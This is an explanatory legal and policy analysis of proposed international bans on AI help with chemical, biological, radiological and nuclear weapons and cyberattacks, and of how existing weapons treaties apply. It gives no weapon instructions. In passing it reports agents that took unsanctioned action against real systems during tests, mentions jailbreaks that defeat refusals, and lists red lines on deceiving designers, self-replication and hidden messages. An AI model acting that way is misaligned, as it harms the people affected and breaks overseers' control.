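# International bans on AI help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks

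## What would the ban forbid, and who has proposed it?

The proposed international ban on AI help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks would be an agreement between states to ensure that AI systems give no meaningful help to anyone trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out a major cyberattack. Governments have concluded no such agreement. Scientists, campaigners and, in one case, ministers have signed shorter texts about what it might contain. These texts mostly propose "red lines", meaning limits on the use, behaviour or abilities of AI that states or developers agree not to cross. Their wording varies considerably, and it determines who could break the ban and how.

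### Basic terms

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are also known by the older name "weapons of mass destruction". Chemical weapons poison people with substances such as nerve agents. Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins from living things to sicken or kill. Nuclear weapons release the energy of the atomic nucleus in an explosion, while radiological weapons spread radioactive contamination without a nuclear explosion. A cyberattack breaks into or disrupts other people's computers or networks for theft, extortion or sabotage. The proposals concern large cyberattacks, above all those on critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and banks.

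The AI systems at issue are mostly general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. Trained on vast amounts of text and other data, they can answer questions, write software and, as "agents", carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, describes two biological risks in its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. AI could give a malicious person knowledge and troubleshooting advice they would otherwise lack, and it could help design pathogens worse than those in nature. The timeline for the second risk is uncertain. Analysts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies add that AI affects nuclear and biological threats differently, which is one reason to be wary of treating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as a single category. Getting fissile material is usually a bigger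 obstacle to building a nuclear bomb than getting advice.

Specialists use "uplift" to mean the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from an AI system. They measure it against what the same person could have done without the system, using search engines, textbooks and colleagues. A chatbot that repeats an encyclopaedia entry on anthrax therefore gives information but next to no uplift.

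Developers try to prevent harmful help by training models to refuse certain requests, filtering questions and answers, and limiting who has access. These safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers set by training, so anyone can run a private copy and modify it, including by training the refusals away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, found that safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations, and that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

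### The Beijing statement

The earliest of the main texts came out of a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. Participants included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and governance scholars such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. On the second day the group presented its proposal to senior Chinese officials, who showed enthusiasm according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

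IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines. Three concern systems escaping control, whether by copying or improving themselves without permission, seeking power, or deceiving their designers and regulators. Under the weapons line, no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The line also covers violations of the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, the treaties that outlaw those weapons. An AI system cannot violate a treaty, which binds states, so the natural reading is that no system should help anyone else violate one.

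This line applies to every actor, including governments as well as terrorist cells, and it permits help that falls short of "substantial". The word "design" is oddly narrow. This matters little for chemical and biological weapons, because the two conventions also cover production and stockpiling. But on a strict reading, the line would allow an AI system to help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon from a known design.

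The cyber line, by contrast, rules out any system that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks" and thereby cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. A system that only writes malicious code for a criminal to launch falls outside the line, however much money the victims lose. The signatories also did not specify how large a loss must be to count as serious. The organisers' press account described the two lines as a call to prohibit systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction and conduct cyberattacks. That summary omits both "substantially" and "autonomously", which removes most of the lines' limits.

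Autonomous attacks have already happened. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. We can't tell from that count alone whether any system crossed the Beijing line, which depends on the size of the losses a system could cause.

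To enforce the red lines, the Beijing signatories proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and open their markets only to countries whose rules meet a global standard. Developers would have to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines. Later in 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* repeated that developers must show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines like those set in Beijing.

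### The Seoul statement

Two months after Beijing, on 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 states and a representative of the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*. The 27 states include the United States, the United Kingdom, France, India, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria, but not China or Russia.

The ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors in advancing the development, production, acquisition or use" of a chemical or biological weapon, or of the means to deliver one. This passage lists more stages than Beijing's "design" but is otherwise narrower. It concerns only non-state actors, such as terrorist groups and criminal gangs, leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, and has no counterpart for cyberattacks.

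The ministers' statement also forbids nothing. The ministers described the risk that remains "without appropriate mitigations". Under this approach, a developer whose model could teach a novice to make a toxin has dealt with the problem if its safeguards reliably prevent that. This condition suits a company that runs its model on its own servers, but it fits poorly with an open-weight release, because users can remove the mitigations.

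The ministers also did not settle how much assistance is "meaningful". They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds, "with the ambition" of having proposals ready before the next summit, in France. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, describes this as a commitment to identify thresholds that developers must not cross without effective mitigation, which is stronger wording than the ministers used.

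### The Global Call and the Athens Roundtable

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly's 80th session, urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including the Chinese developer Z.ai. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue signed this text too, as did Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

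The text they signed sets no specific limit on weapons. It lists engineered pandemics among the dangers and leaves governments to set the limits. The campaign gives examples only in its FAQ, where it notes that it endorses none of them in particular and that the answers may not reflect every signatory's view. The weapons example would prohibit the deployment of AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". This wording omits "substantially" and so sets no threshold. Taken literally, it would cover a system that gives even one useful hint.

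The cyber example is much more detailed. It would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, and the organisers list three things that it should cover at the least:

- mass deception campaigns that let novices harvest passwords and other credentials at scale;
- autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure from first intrusion to final damage;
- the discovery and exploitation of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's maker, at a pace that defenders cannot match with repairs.

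Unlike the Beijing line on cyberattacks, this one covers a human attacker using an AI assistant, at least where stolen credentials are involved. But "uncontrolled" is loose, and seems to let a developer give the same agent to vetted customers.

Even under the organisers' plan, no treaty would exist by the deadline. They hope that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly will take up a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states will start them with a joint statement. Since the launch, they report workshops, conferences and contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries, but no agreement between governments.

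One of those meetings produced the fullest attempt at wording the red lines. The Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law, met in London on 4 December 2025, and 76 experts from 16 countries spent part of the day discussing red lines in private. They included people from national AI safety institutes, the OECD, UNESCO and leading AI companies. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, published in February 2026, records the discussion and covers seven domains, including CBRN threats and offensive cyber capabilities. The organisers warn that the specific lines "do not represent full consensus" and are ideas that drew notable support.

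The participants discussed strictly prohibiting AI responses that include information able to assist malicious actors in developing CBRN weapons. Guardrails might, for instance, stop a system from generating formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences that someone could use to make an agent. This would be impractical as a legal rule, because a great deal of ordinary chemistry can assist such actors and the wording has no qualifier such as "substantially". It would most restrict the specialised models that scientists use to design molecules and proteins. In its chapter on psychological manipulation, but not in the one on weapons, the same report commends controlled uplift studies, which compare what people achieve alone, what people achieve with AI and what AI achieves by itself.

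In the cyber discussion, by contrast, participants identified the danger of systems that plan attacks and find and exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders can respond, but neither of the two red lines recorded under that heading would stop a model from helping a person break into a hospital's network. One would ban models able to hide secret messages in their outputs, and the other would keep insufficiently audited models away from sensitive data and infrastructure.

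The scientists of the Beijing meeting now put cyberattacks first. At their fifth dialogue, in April 2026, they signed a declaration asking states to commit to coordinated prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warn that, on current trends, private actors with minimal technical skill will gain some state-level attack capabilities within a year, and that biological risks are not far behind, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The priorities Tsinghua lists, such as hardening safeguards and protecting infrastructure, are defensive and do not include a new prohibition.

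| | IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, 2024 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 (examples only) | The Future Society, Athens Roundtable, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would be bound | Developers, through national rules | Nobody; ministers state a shared view | AI providers, through a treaty and national law | Developers, by implication |
| What it would forbid | Systems that increase weapon-design ability; systems able to attack autonomously | Nothing; it names a risk | Deployment of systems that facilitate weapons; uncontrolled release of offensive cyber agents | Answers that can assist weapon-making; models that communicate covertly; unaudited access to sensitive data |
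| Which weapons | Weapons of mass destruction | Chemical and biological | Weapons of mass destruction | All four CBRN types |
| Threshold | "Substantially"; for cyber, serious loss | "Meaningfully", without mitigations | None for weapons; for cyber, ability to disrupt critical infrastructure | None |
| Help to whom | Any actor | Non-state actors | Unspecified | "Malicious actors" |
| Who stands behind it | Scientists and governance experts | 27 states and the EU | Individuals and organisations | No signatories; a record of discussion |

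None of the four texts is legally binding. Governments put their names to only the Seoul text, which is a political statement, and the others are appeals or minutes. A government that ignored all four might well still violate older weapons treaties.

### Use, behaviour and capability

A ban could restrict what people do with AI, how a system responds to requests, or what the system is able to do at all. The texts above switch between these, sometimes within a few pages. The Athens Roundtable organisers' summary table lists as unacceptable the *use* of AI by malicious actors to obtain detailed weapon instructions, but the red line itself concerns the system's *responses*. The introduction to the same chapter warns of systems that *can* significantly uplift states and private actors.

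If a member of an armed group asks a chatbot how to produce a toxin and it refuses, the outcome depends on the type of ban. Under a ban on use, the person has broken the ban by trying, and the police may pursue them. Under a ban on behaviour, the developer has complied because the system refused. Under a ban on capability, the refusal is not enough, because the model still contains the knowledge and someone might extract it with a cleverer request or from a stolen copy.

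In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a group of researchers and executives that includes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of IDAIS, explain why limits on use and limits on behaviour need different kinds of enforcement. States usually enforce limits on use by penalising violations after they happen. Regulators can enforce limits on behaviour beforehand through design requirements, as they do with aircraft safety rules. The group's list of possible limits on behaviour includes "no advising on weapons of mass destruction" and "no breaking into computer systems". They concede that the first is difficult to define, because effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. For example, a trained chemist may be able to use information that a schoolchild could not.

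Schwab and colleagues instead separate prohibitions on capability, on use and on outcome, meaning a specified harmful result whatever the design or intent. The Beijing cyber line mixes capability and outcome, since it concerns what a system can do but measures that by the resulting loss. They examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union, and found that prohibitions address use nearly four times more often than capability. Enforcement therefore "waits on harm", in their words. A court can still do something useful after a fraud or a forged image, but there may be little left to do after an engineered epidemic, and this is the strongest reason for a ban that acts earlier than criminal law does.

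A ban on certain AI behaviour raises the problem of proving that systems comply. The essay on the OECD site would require systems to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, even under pressure from a determined user, and to give no detailed, actionable assistance to "unauthorised" users, a word that leaves room for vetted researchers. Users already defeat refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round the safeguards, and the essay acknowledges that developers of today's language models probably cannot prove that their systems will always obey such a rule. It argues that they should then build something else, just as a reactor operator must demonstrate safety before starting up, whether or not anyone yet knows how. Applied literally, this would keep most current chatbots off the market. To ban the behaviour without that result, states would have to write an accepted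 failure rate into the rule, which none of the four texts attempts.

A ban on capability avoids the contest between safeguards and jailbreaks, but it also rules out more of the legitimate uses. The knowledge that helps a poisoner also helps a toxicologist, and a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software is as useful to the bank as to a thief. To comply, a developer would have to remove the knowledge from the model, withhold the model, or never train it. For an open-weight model, though, other kinds of limits on the developer accomplish little, because once the parameters are public the developer can no longer refuse a request or close an account. A state can then act only against the people who use the copies.

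## Do existing weapons treaties already forbid AI assistance?

None of the red-line texts binds a government, but most governments have already promised not to help others obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They did so in four treaties, concluded between 1968 and 2017, and the UN Security Council added a resolution in 2004. None of these five documents mentions AI. Each has an assistance clause, which forbids helping others do what the document prohibits, but the wording differs. In general, the clauses forbid a government to use an AI system to arm another government. They are much weaker when a private company's model helps a private group, which is the case the Seoul ministers had in mind.

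### The general-purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and has 190 parties, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Under Article I, each party agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means preventing disease, as vaccines do.

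The Biological Weapons Convention uses a general-purpose criterion, which defines a banned weapon by the purpose for which someone holds a material, not by a list of materials. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a government that grew tonnes of them with no medical reason would break the convention.

Because the ban has no list of agents, it covers ones that nobody had imagined in 1972. The parties confirmed this in 2011 in the *Final Document* of the Seventh BWC Review Conference, one of the meetings they hold about every five years to review the treaty. They declared that Article I covers artificially created agents as well as natural ones, whatever their origin or method of production. They also agreed that it applies to scientific developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields, which include AI. So if a scientist uses an AI model to design a toxin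 unknown in nature, the ban covers that toxin as soon as someone makes it without a peaceful reason.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993, works the same way. Article II defines toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The CWC also lists chemicals in schedules, but these guide inspections and do not limit the ban. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was a chemical weapon under the treaty, even though the parties had not yet added that family of chemicals to the schedules.

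The criterion does less to control AI systems themselves, because it applies to materials. A design for a toxin is not a toxin, and a model that can produce the design is not, on any ordinary reading, an agent or a means of delivering one. Asking whether the model has a peaceful purpose would not help much either, since a general-purpose model has thousands of them. The criterion does cover someone who uses the model to design an agent for a weapon, because that person is developing the weapon. Whether anyone else is at fault depends on the assistance clauses.

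### Biological weapons

Under Article III of the BWC, each party undertakes not to transfer the banned items "to any recipient whatsoever", and not to assist "any State, group of States or international organizations" in any way to make or acquire them. The promise on transfers covers every recipient, including terrorists, but it concerns things such as agents, weapons and equipment. Advice counts as assistance, but that promise covers only help to states and international organisations. Neither promise therefore covers advice that a chatbot gives to a terrorist.

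This gap is easy to miss. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes Article III as covering assistance to "anyone", a word the article does not use.

The parties have tried to deal with the problem by declaration. In 2011 they reaffirmed that Article III is broad enough to cover every recipient, from international bodies to those at "sub-national levels". The Seventh BWC Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) records that they had agreed the same sentence in 2006. A generous reading would extend the whole article to private groups, but the drafters used "recipient" for transfers, so the parties may only have confirmed what the treaty already covered.

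Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention covers private people. It requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of biological weapons within its territory, or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. A government must therefore stop a terrorist cell from growing bacteria for a weapon. But the article does not list assistance. If a company in one country advises a cell in another, nobody in the company's country has developed or acquired a weapon, so the duty to act falls on the cell's country.

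At the 2011 conference the parties went further and called for criminal laws that also apply to a country's nationals abroad, where its constitution allows. They also noted the value of measures to stop anyone from transferring agents for hostile purposes. But these are requests, and a government that ignored them could still claim to comply with Article IV.

### Chemical weapons

The CWC has no such gap, because Article I(1)(d) commits each party never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits. In *The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities*, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, takes "anyone" in identical wording to include individuals and armed groups as well as states. India's national authority for the convention (NACWC) reads the clause the same way in *Information About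 the Convention*.

Article VII requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids a state to do. Each party must back this with criminal penalties, which must also apply to its nationals abroad. Since a state may not assist anyone with chemical weapons, its residents may not do so either. A chemist in a country that has passed these laws commits a crime by knowingly coaching a poisoner by email, even if the poisoner lives on another continent.

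This makes the CWC the existing treaty closest to the proposed ban. A government would not need a new treaty to prosecute someone who knowingly used an AI system to coach a poisoner, provided its own criminal law covers the offence.

### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its parties into two groups with different duties. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China are the nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Under Article I, as printed in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, they promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to any recipient and not to help "any non-nuclear-weapon State" in any way to make or acquire one. As in Article III of the BWC, the ban on transfers covers any recipient, but the ban on assistance does not cover help to terrorist groups, because they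 are not states.

Under Article II of the NPT, the other parties promise not to make or receive nuclear weapons, and "not to seek or receive any assistance" in making them, but they do not promise to withhold help from others. If the government of a non-nuclear state lent its best AI system to another country's bomb programme, it would break neither Article I nor Article II. The country that accepted the help would break Article II, if it had joined the treaty. Article III restricts what parties may supply to non-nuclear states, but it covers only nuclear material and specially designed equipment, not advice. This gap matters less for AI because the United States and China, where most leading developers are, both fall under Article I.

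The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has the broadest ban on assistance of any nuclear treaty. Article 1(1)(e) repeats the CWC's ban on assisting "anyone", and another paragraph forbids seeking or receiving assistance. But no nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty does not bind the countries whose AI companies matter most.

Campaigners read the nuclear ban treaty's prohibition on assistance very broadly. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement*, one party, Kazakhstan, broke the prohibition in 2024, and the conduct of 39 states outside the treaty was incompatible with it. Most of those 39 are allies that rely on another country's nuclear weapons for protection. The treaty does not bind any of them, so the count reflects how broadly the Monitor interprets "assistance" rather than how many states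 broke the law.

### Resolution 1540 and the radiological gap

In 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind every UN member. The resolution bars governments from supporting non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires governments to pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and those laws must cover accomplices and people who assist. This adds little for chemical weapons, but for biological and nuclear weapons it creates a duty to outlaw help to terrorists, which the BWC and the NPT lack.

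The Council defined a non-state actor as any person or entity that does not act under a state's lawful authority, so an AI company counts as one and national laws on assistance should apply to it. The resolution also requires controls on sensitive materials and technology, including export controls. But it lets each government decide which laws are appropriate and effective, and a government that has never considered AI models can say that its general law on accomplices is enough.

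Almost none of these rules cover radiological weapons. The two nuclear treaties cover nuclear weapons and "other nuclear explosive devices", and a dirty bomb is neither, because it uses ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material. The BWC covers living agents and toxins, and the CWC covers chemicals that harm through chemical action rather than radiation. Resolution 1540 names only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed the main elements of a radiological weapons treaty, but states never concluded one.

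The remaining restrictions are in criminal law. Parties to the 2005 International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism must punish people who make or possess a radioactive device with intent to kill, along with their accomplices. This helps against terrorists, but the convention does not forbid a state to build such a weapon or help another state build one.

This gap may matter because, in one study, an AI model gave a confirmed material benefit only for planning radiological attacks. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, most of them from Amazon, asked people with little scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had an AI model and others had only public tools such as a search engine, and experts graded the plans.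 The result suggests that a ban should name radiological weapons, as the Athens Roundtable participants did and the Seoul ministers did not. It does not establish that they are the main danger, because the study tested written plans rather than working devices and was one company's pre-release evaluation.

### When information counts as assistance

Authorities on the treaties mostly agree that giving a would-be weapon-maker knowledge counts as assistance, as giving money or materials does. The ICRC quotes a standard commentary on the CWC in which assistance includes "technological-scientific know-how" as well as money and staff. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists "the provision of expert information" as a form of assistance.

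Australia read the same words much more narrowly in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. When it joined, it declared that "assist" meant "actual and direct physical participation", which would exclude anything a chatbot does. The ICRC prefers the broad reading because the treaty covers assistance "in any way", and it reports that most parties to the treaty prefer it too.

If know-how counts as assistance, it should make no difference whether it comes in a letter, a lecture or a model's answer. This is an argument by analogy, though, because neither the ICRC nor the Monitor applies the clauses to AI. They discuss the transit of weapons, bank loans, missile parts and military exercises.

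The next difficulty is how much the help must contribute. In the ICRC's view, conduct counts as assistance if it would "in the normal course of events, contribute significantly" to the banned activity. The help need not be essential, but "remote or minimal contributions" do not count. This test resembles the Beijing statement's "substantially", but it is not quite the same as uplift. Someone following a published recipe might rely heavily on a chatbot at every stage, even though they could have managed with the recipe alone. The chatbot's contribution could then be significant while its uplift was close to zero.

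The ICRC treats the duty not to assist as separate from the duty not to make weapons, so help can break the clause even if no weapon results. The Monitor adds that the banned activity must be under way or close in time, and "cannot be only a theoretical possibility". Under that limit, a developer who publishes a model that some unknown person might one day misuse would seem not to break the clause.

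### Knowledge and intent

The assistance clauses do not specify what the helper must know or want. When states negotiated the TPNW, Sweden proposed adding the word "intentionally", and the other states refused. According to the ICRC's record of the talks, Austria suggested that knowledge was enough. After the treaty's adoption, Austria declared that the clause concerned measures with "the object and purpose of actively supporting" banned activities, which is closer to requiring intent. South Africa spoke of states that "knowingly" finance such activities. Under the Monitor's interpretation, the helper must know that the conduct would assist a banned activity in the ordinary course of events.

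Lawyers often turn for guidance to a general rule, Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state that helps another state break international law is responsible under Article 16 if it acts "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act" and the act would also be unlawful for the helper. In its commentary, the Commission also required that the helper intend to facilitate the wrongful act. Lawyers still disagree about whether knowledge alone is enough.

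Article 16 covers only help from one state to another, so it does not apply to a government whose citizens help terrorists. Because of its second condition, it would probably also not apply if the United States helped a non-nuclear party to the NPT build a nuclear weapon, since the NPT does not forbid the United States to make nuclear weapons. Only Article I of the NPT would apply.

For AI, what a developer has to know matters more than whether the standard is knowledge or intent. A company that releases a capable model to millions of people can be fairly sure that some of them are malicious, but that is different from knowing about a plot, and nothing in these texts clearly treats such general awareness as enough. If the police warn the company that an account belongs to a group making nerve agent, and the company keeps the account open, it has knowledge on any reading. Having done so only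 for the subscription fee is unlikely to be a defense in court.

### Whether a developer's act is the state's

The treaties bind states, not private developers. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its officials and agencies, of bodies that exercise governmental powers, and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A state is not responsible for a company's conduct simply because it hosts or licenses the company.

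The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor takes a stronger position. It claims that a state is responsible when a company operating there makes key components for a nuclear weapon. On this theory, a government breaks the treaty as soon as the company does something wrong, even if the government's laws and policing were adequate. As a general rule this goes too far. It is safer to argue that the state is responsible only if it failed to pass or enforce a law that a treaty required.

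Whether AI assistance is illegal therefore depends largely on the wording of those national laws. Ireland's *Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Act 2019*, for example, makes it an offence to transfer a nuclear weapon. The Act defines a transfer as moving the weapon or changing who owns or controls it, so sending someone a file of model parameters would not count.

### An open-weight model and a terrorist group

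Suppose a company publishes the parameters of a general-purpose model. A few months later, a terrorist group in another country downloads the model, trains it to stop refusing requests, and gets useful advice on making a weapon. The company has never heard of the group. Both countries are parties to every treaty discussed above, but the company's country has no law on publishing models.

These treaties require laws that make the group's members criminals, and the country where they work must pursue them. It is less clear how the treaties apply to the company's government.

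| Instrument | Did the company's government break it? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| BWC | No | The group is not a state, the model is not a banned item, and the group works outside the government's jurisdiction |
| CWC | Probably not | Help to "anyone" counts, but the company did not know of the group |
| NPT | No | The group is not a state |
| TPNW | Probably not | As for the CWC |
| Resolution 1540 | Unclear | The government must outlaw assistance, but the resolution leaves it to judge how |
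| Article 16 | No | It covers only help to another state |
| Nuclear Terrorism Convention | No | It reaches people who contribute intentionally |

Resolution 1540's export controls do little to restrict open-weight AI models, because the main international export-control arrangements exempt information in the public domain, and these models enter the public domain when they are released.

The result would be different if the company had kept the model on its own servers and its staff had read the group's conversations and done nothing. The CWC would then require the company's government to treat that as a crime, as would Resolution 1540 for biological and nuclear weapons. With an open-weight model, nobody at the company can see the conversations, so the company never learns what would make it liable. The law therefore gives developers some incentive, unfortunately, to prefer the kind of release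 they can control least, though they also have other reasons for choosing how to release a model.

The case is harder if the company tested the model before publishing it and found that it gave novices substantial help with nerve agents. The company then knew what the model could do, though not who would use it. A prosecutor could argue, using the ICRC's formula, that in the normal course of events such a release would contribute significantly to someone's weapon. The defence would answer that no plot existed at the time, so on the Monitor's reading the danger was only theoretical. Under the existing wording the defence probably wins. The prosecution would have a much better case if the company had the same test results and gave the model privately to a customer it suspected.

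If the release helps a government's secret weapons programme instead of terrorists, the promises not to assist such programmes in the BWC become relevant, as do those in the NPT if the company's country is a nuclear-weapon state. A violation would still require knowledge and a link between the company and its own government. A government that ordered the release to help the other country would break both treaties, but one that merely allowed it probably would not.

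### Reinterpretation, a protocol or a new treaty

Governments that want to close these gaps could agree on what the old treaties mean, add to them, or write something new.

An agreed interpretation is the easiest of these options. Under the general law of treaties, interpreters take into account a later agreement among the parties about a treaty's meaning, and that agreement needs no ratification. The BWC's parties have done this before on a bigger point. Article I covers developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining biological weapons but does not mention using them, yet the parties declared in 2006 and 2011 that use is "effectively" a violation.

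They could similarly declare that a model's answers can count as assistance, and that the laws Article IV requires should punish people who knowingly give such help to anyone. They could also try to settle what a developer is presumed to know after a bad test result. They could not easily declare that "any State, group of States or international organizations" includes a terrorist cell, because a court or a reluctant government would see that as amending the treaty rather than interpreting it.

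The next opportunity is the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027 according to the brochure *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022). A working group on strengthening the treaty is supposed to report to that conference, or to an earlier special conference if parties ask for one. Its mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), requires the group to adopt its report by consensus, so a single government can block it. SIPRI reports that procedural deadlock prevented the group from adopting the report at the end of 2025 and also left that year's meeting of the parties without agreed results.

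The 2016 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention produced a document that "fell far short" of what many sought, Mackby (2017) wrote in *Disputes Mire BWC Review Conference*. But the parties did repeat that Article I applies to scientific developments, as a British minister told Parliament in Hansard's *Tuesday 10th January 2017* (2017). Parties seem able to reaffirm old language even when a conference goes badly, but they need a more successful one to agree on anything new. A short sentence on AI, attached to the existing statement on scientific developments, would therefore have a better chance of adoption than a paragraph about developers' duties.

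The second option, a protocol, is a separate agreement that adds to a treaty and binds only the states that ratify it. Negotiators have tried to add one to the BWC. A draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1999) included a part on strengthening Article III, although that part's title was in square brackets, which usually means delegations had not agreed on it. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. NTI notes that efforts to negotiate a verification protocol began in 1991, and the convention still has no formal system for checking compliance.

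A protocol on assistance alone could be much shorter. It would extend Article III of the BWC to cover help given to "anyone" and add assistance to the acts listed in Article IV. The CWC already does both, so governments could hardly object that the idea is untried. They could still object that a protocol without inspections would be weak, or that any new restriction threatens peaceful biology, and reopening the BWC even for this small change might revive those older disputes.

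An equivalent amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has almost no chance of succeeding. It needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The same groups must then ratify it before it takes effect, and it binds only the parties that ratify it.

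A new treaty could cover all four weapon types and cyberattacks with a single rule. It could also impose duties that the old treaties don't contain under any reading, such as testing whether a model can help with weapons before publishing it. But governments would have to negotiate everything, including who is a party and what counts as help.

Existing drafts do not make this much easier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete treaty text, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how AI companies train models. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. These limits are meant to prevent AI far more capable than people, so they would reduce misuse only as a side effect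 and might not restrict a smaller model that is good at chemistry. The team concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

A treaty that covers only AI help with weapons would be easier to write than a temporary pause on AI development in at least one respect, because it would not need to say when it ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the BWC, the NPT and the TPNW, and found none that specifies conditions under which the whole treaty ends. This lack of precedent is a problem for a temporary pause, because the parties need to know when they may resume development. Nobody expects help with nerve agents to become acceptable later, so a ban on it can be permanent, with an ordinary right to withdraw.

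A new treaty might also weaken existing ones. If it prohibited only "meaningful" help from AI, a government accused of violating the CWC could argue that states had now accepted lesser help, even though the CWC forbids assistance "in any way". Drafters could remove most of this risk by including a sentence that preserves existing obligations.

An agreed interpretation of the biological weapons treaty in 2027 is worth attempting, because it would take little effort and the parties have read the text broadly before. The chemical weapons treaty's wording is already adequate, and governments mainly need to check that their own assistance offences cover people who knowingly supply AI help. Treaty rules on radiological weapons and a duty to test models before release would need a new treaty or a Security Council resolution that extends Resolution 1540, because no interpretation can create them.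 A resolution would not need ratification, but any of the Council's five permanent members could veto it.

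## How much does AI now help people make such weapons?

Under the existing treaties, and probably under any new one, a developer's guilt would depend on how much its model helps a weapon-maker and whether the developer knew. Only tests can establish how much a model helps, and most tests so far concern biology. In on-screen tests, untrained people give much better answers with AI. In the one large laboratory trial, however, people with AI finished the work no more often than people without it. There is much less evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a good part of it comes from one company's study.

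### The first trials

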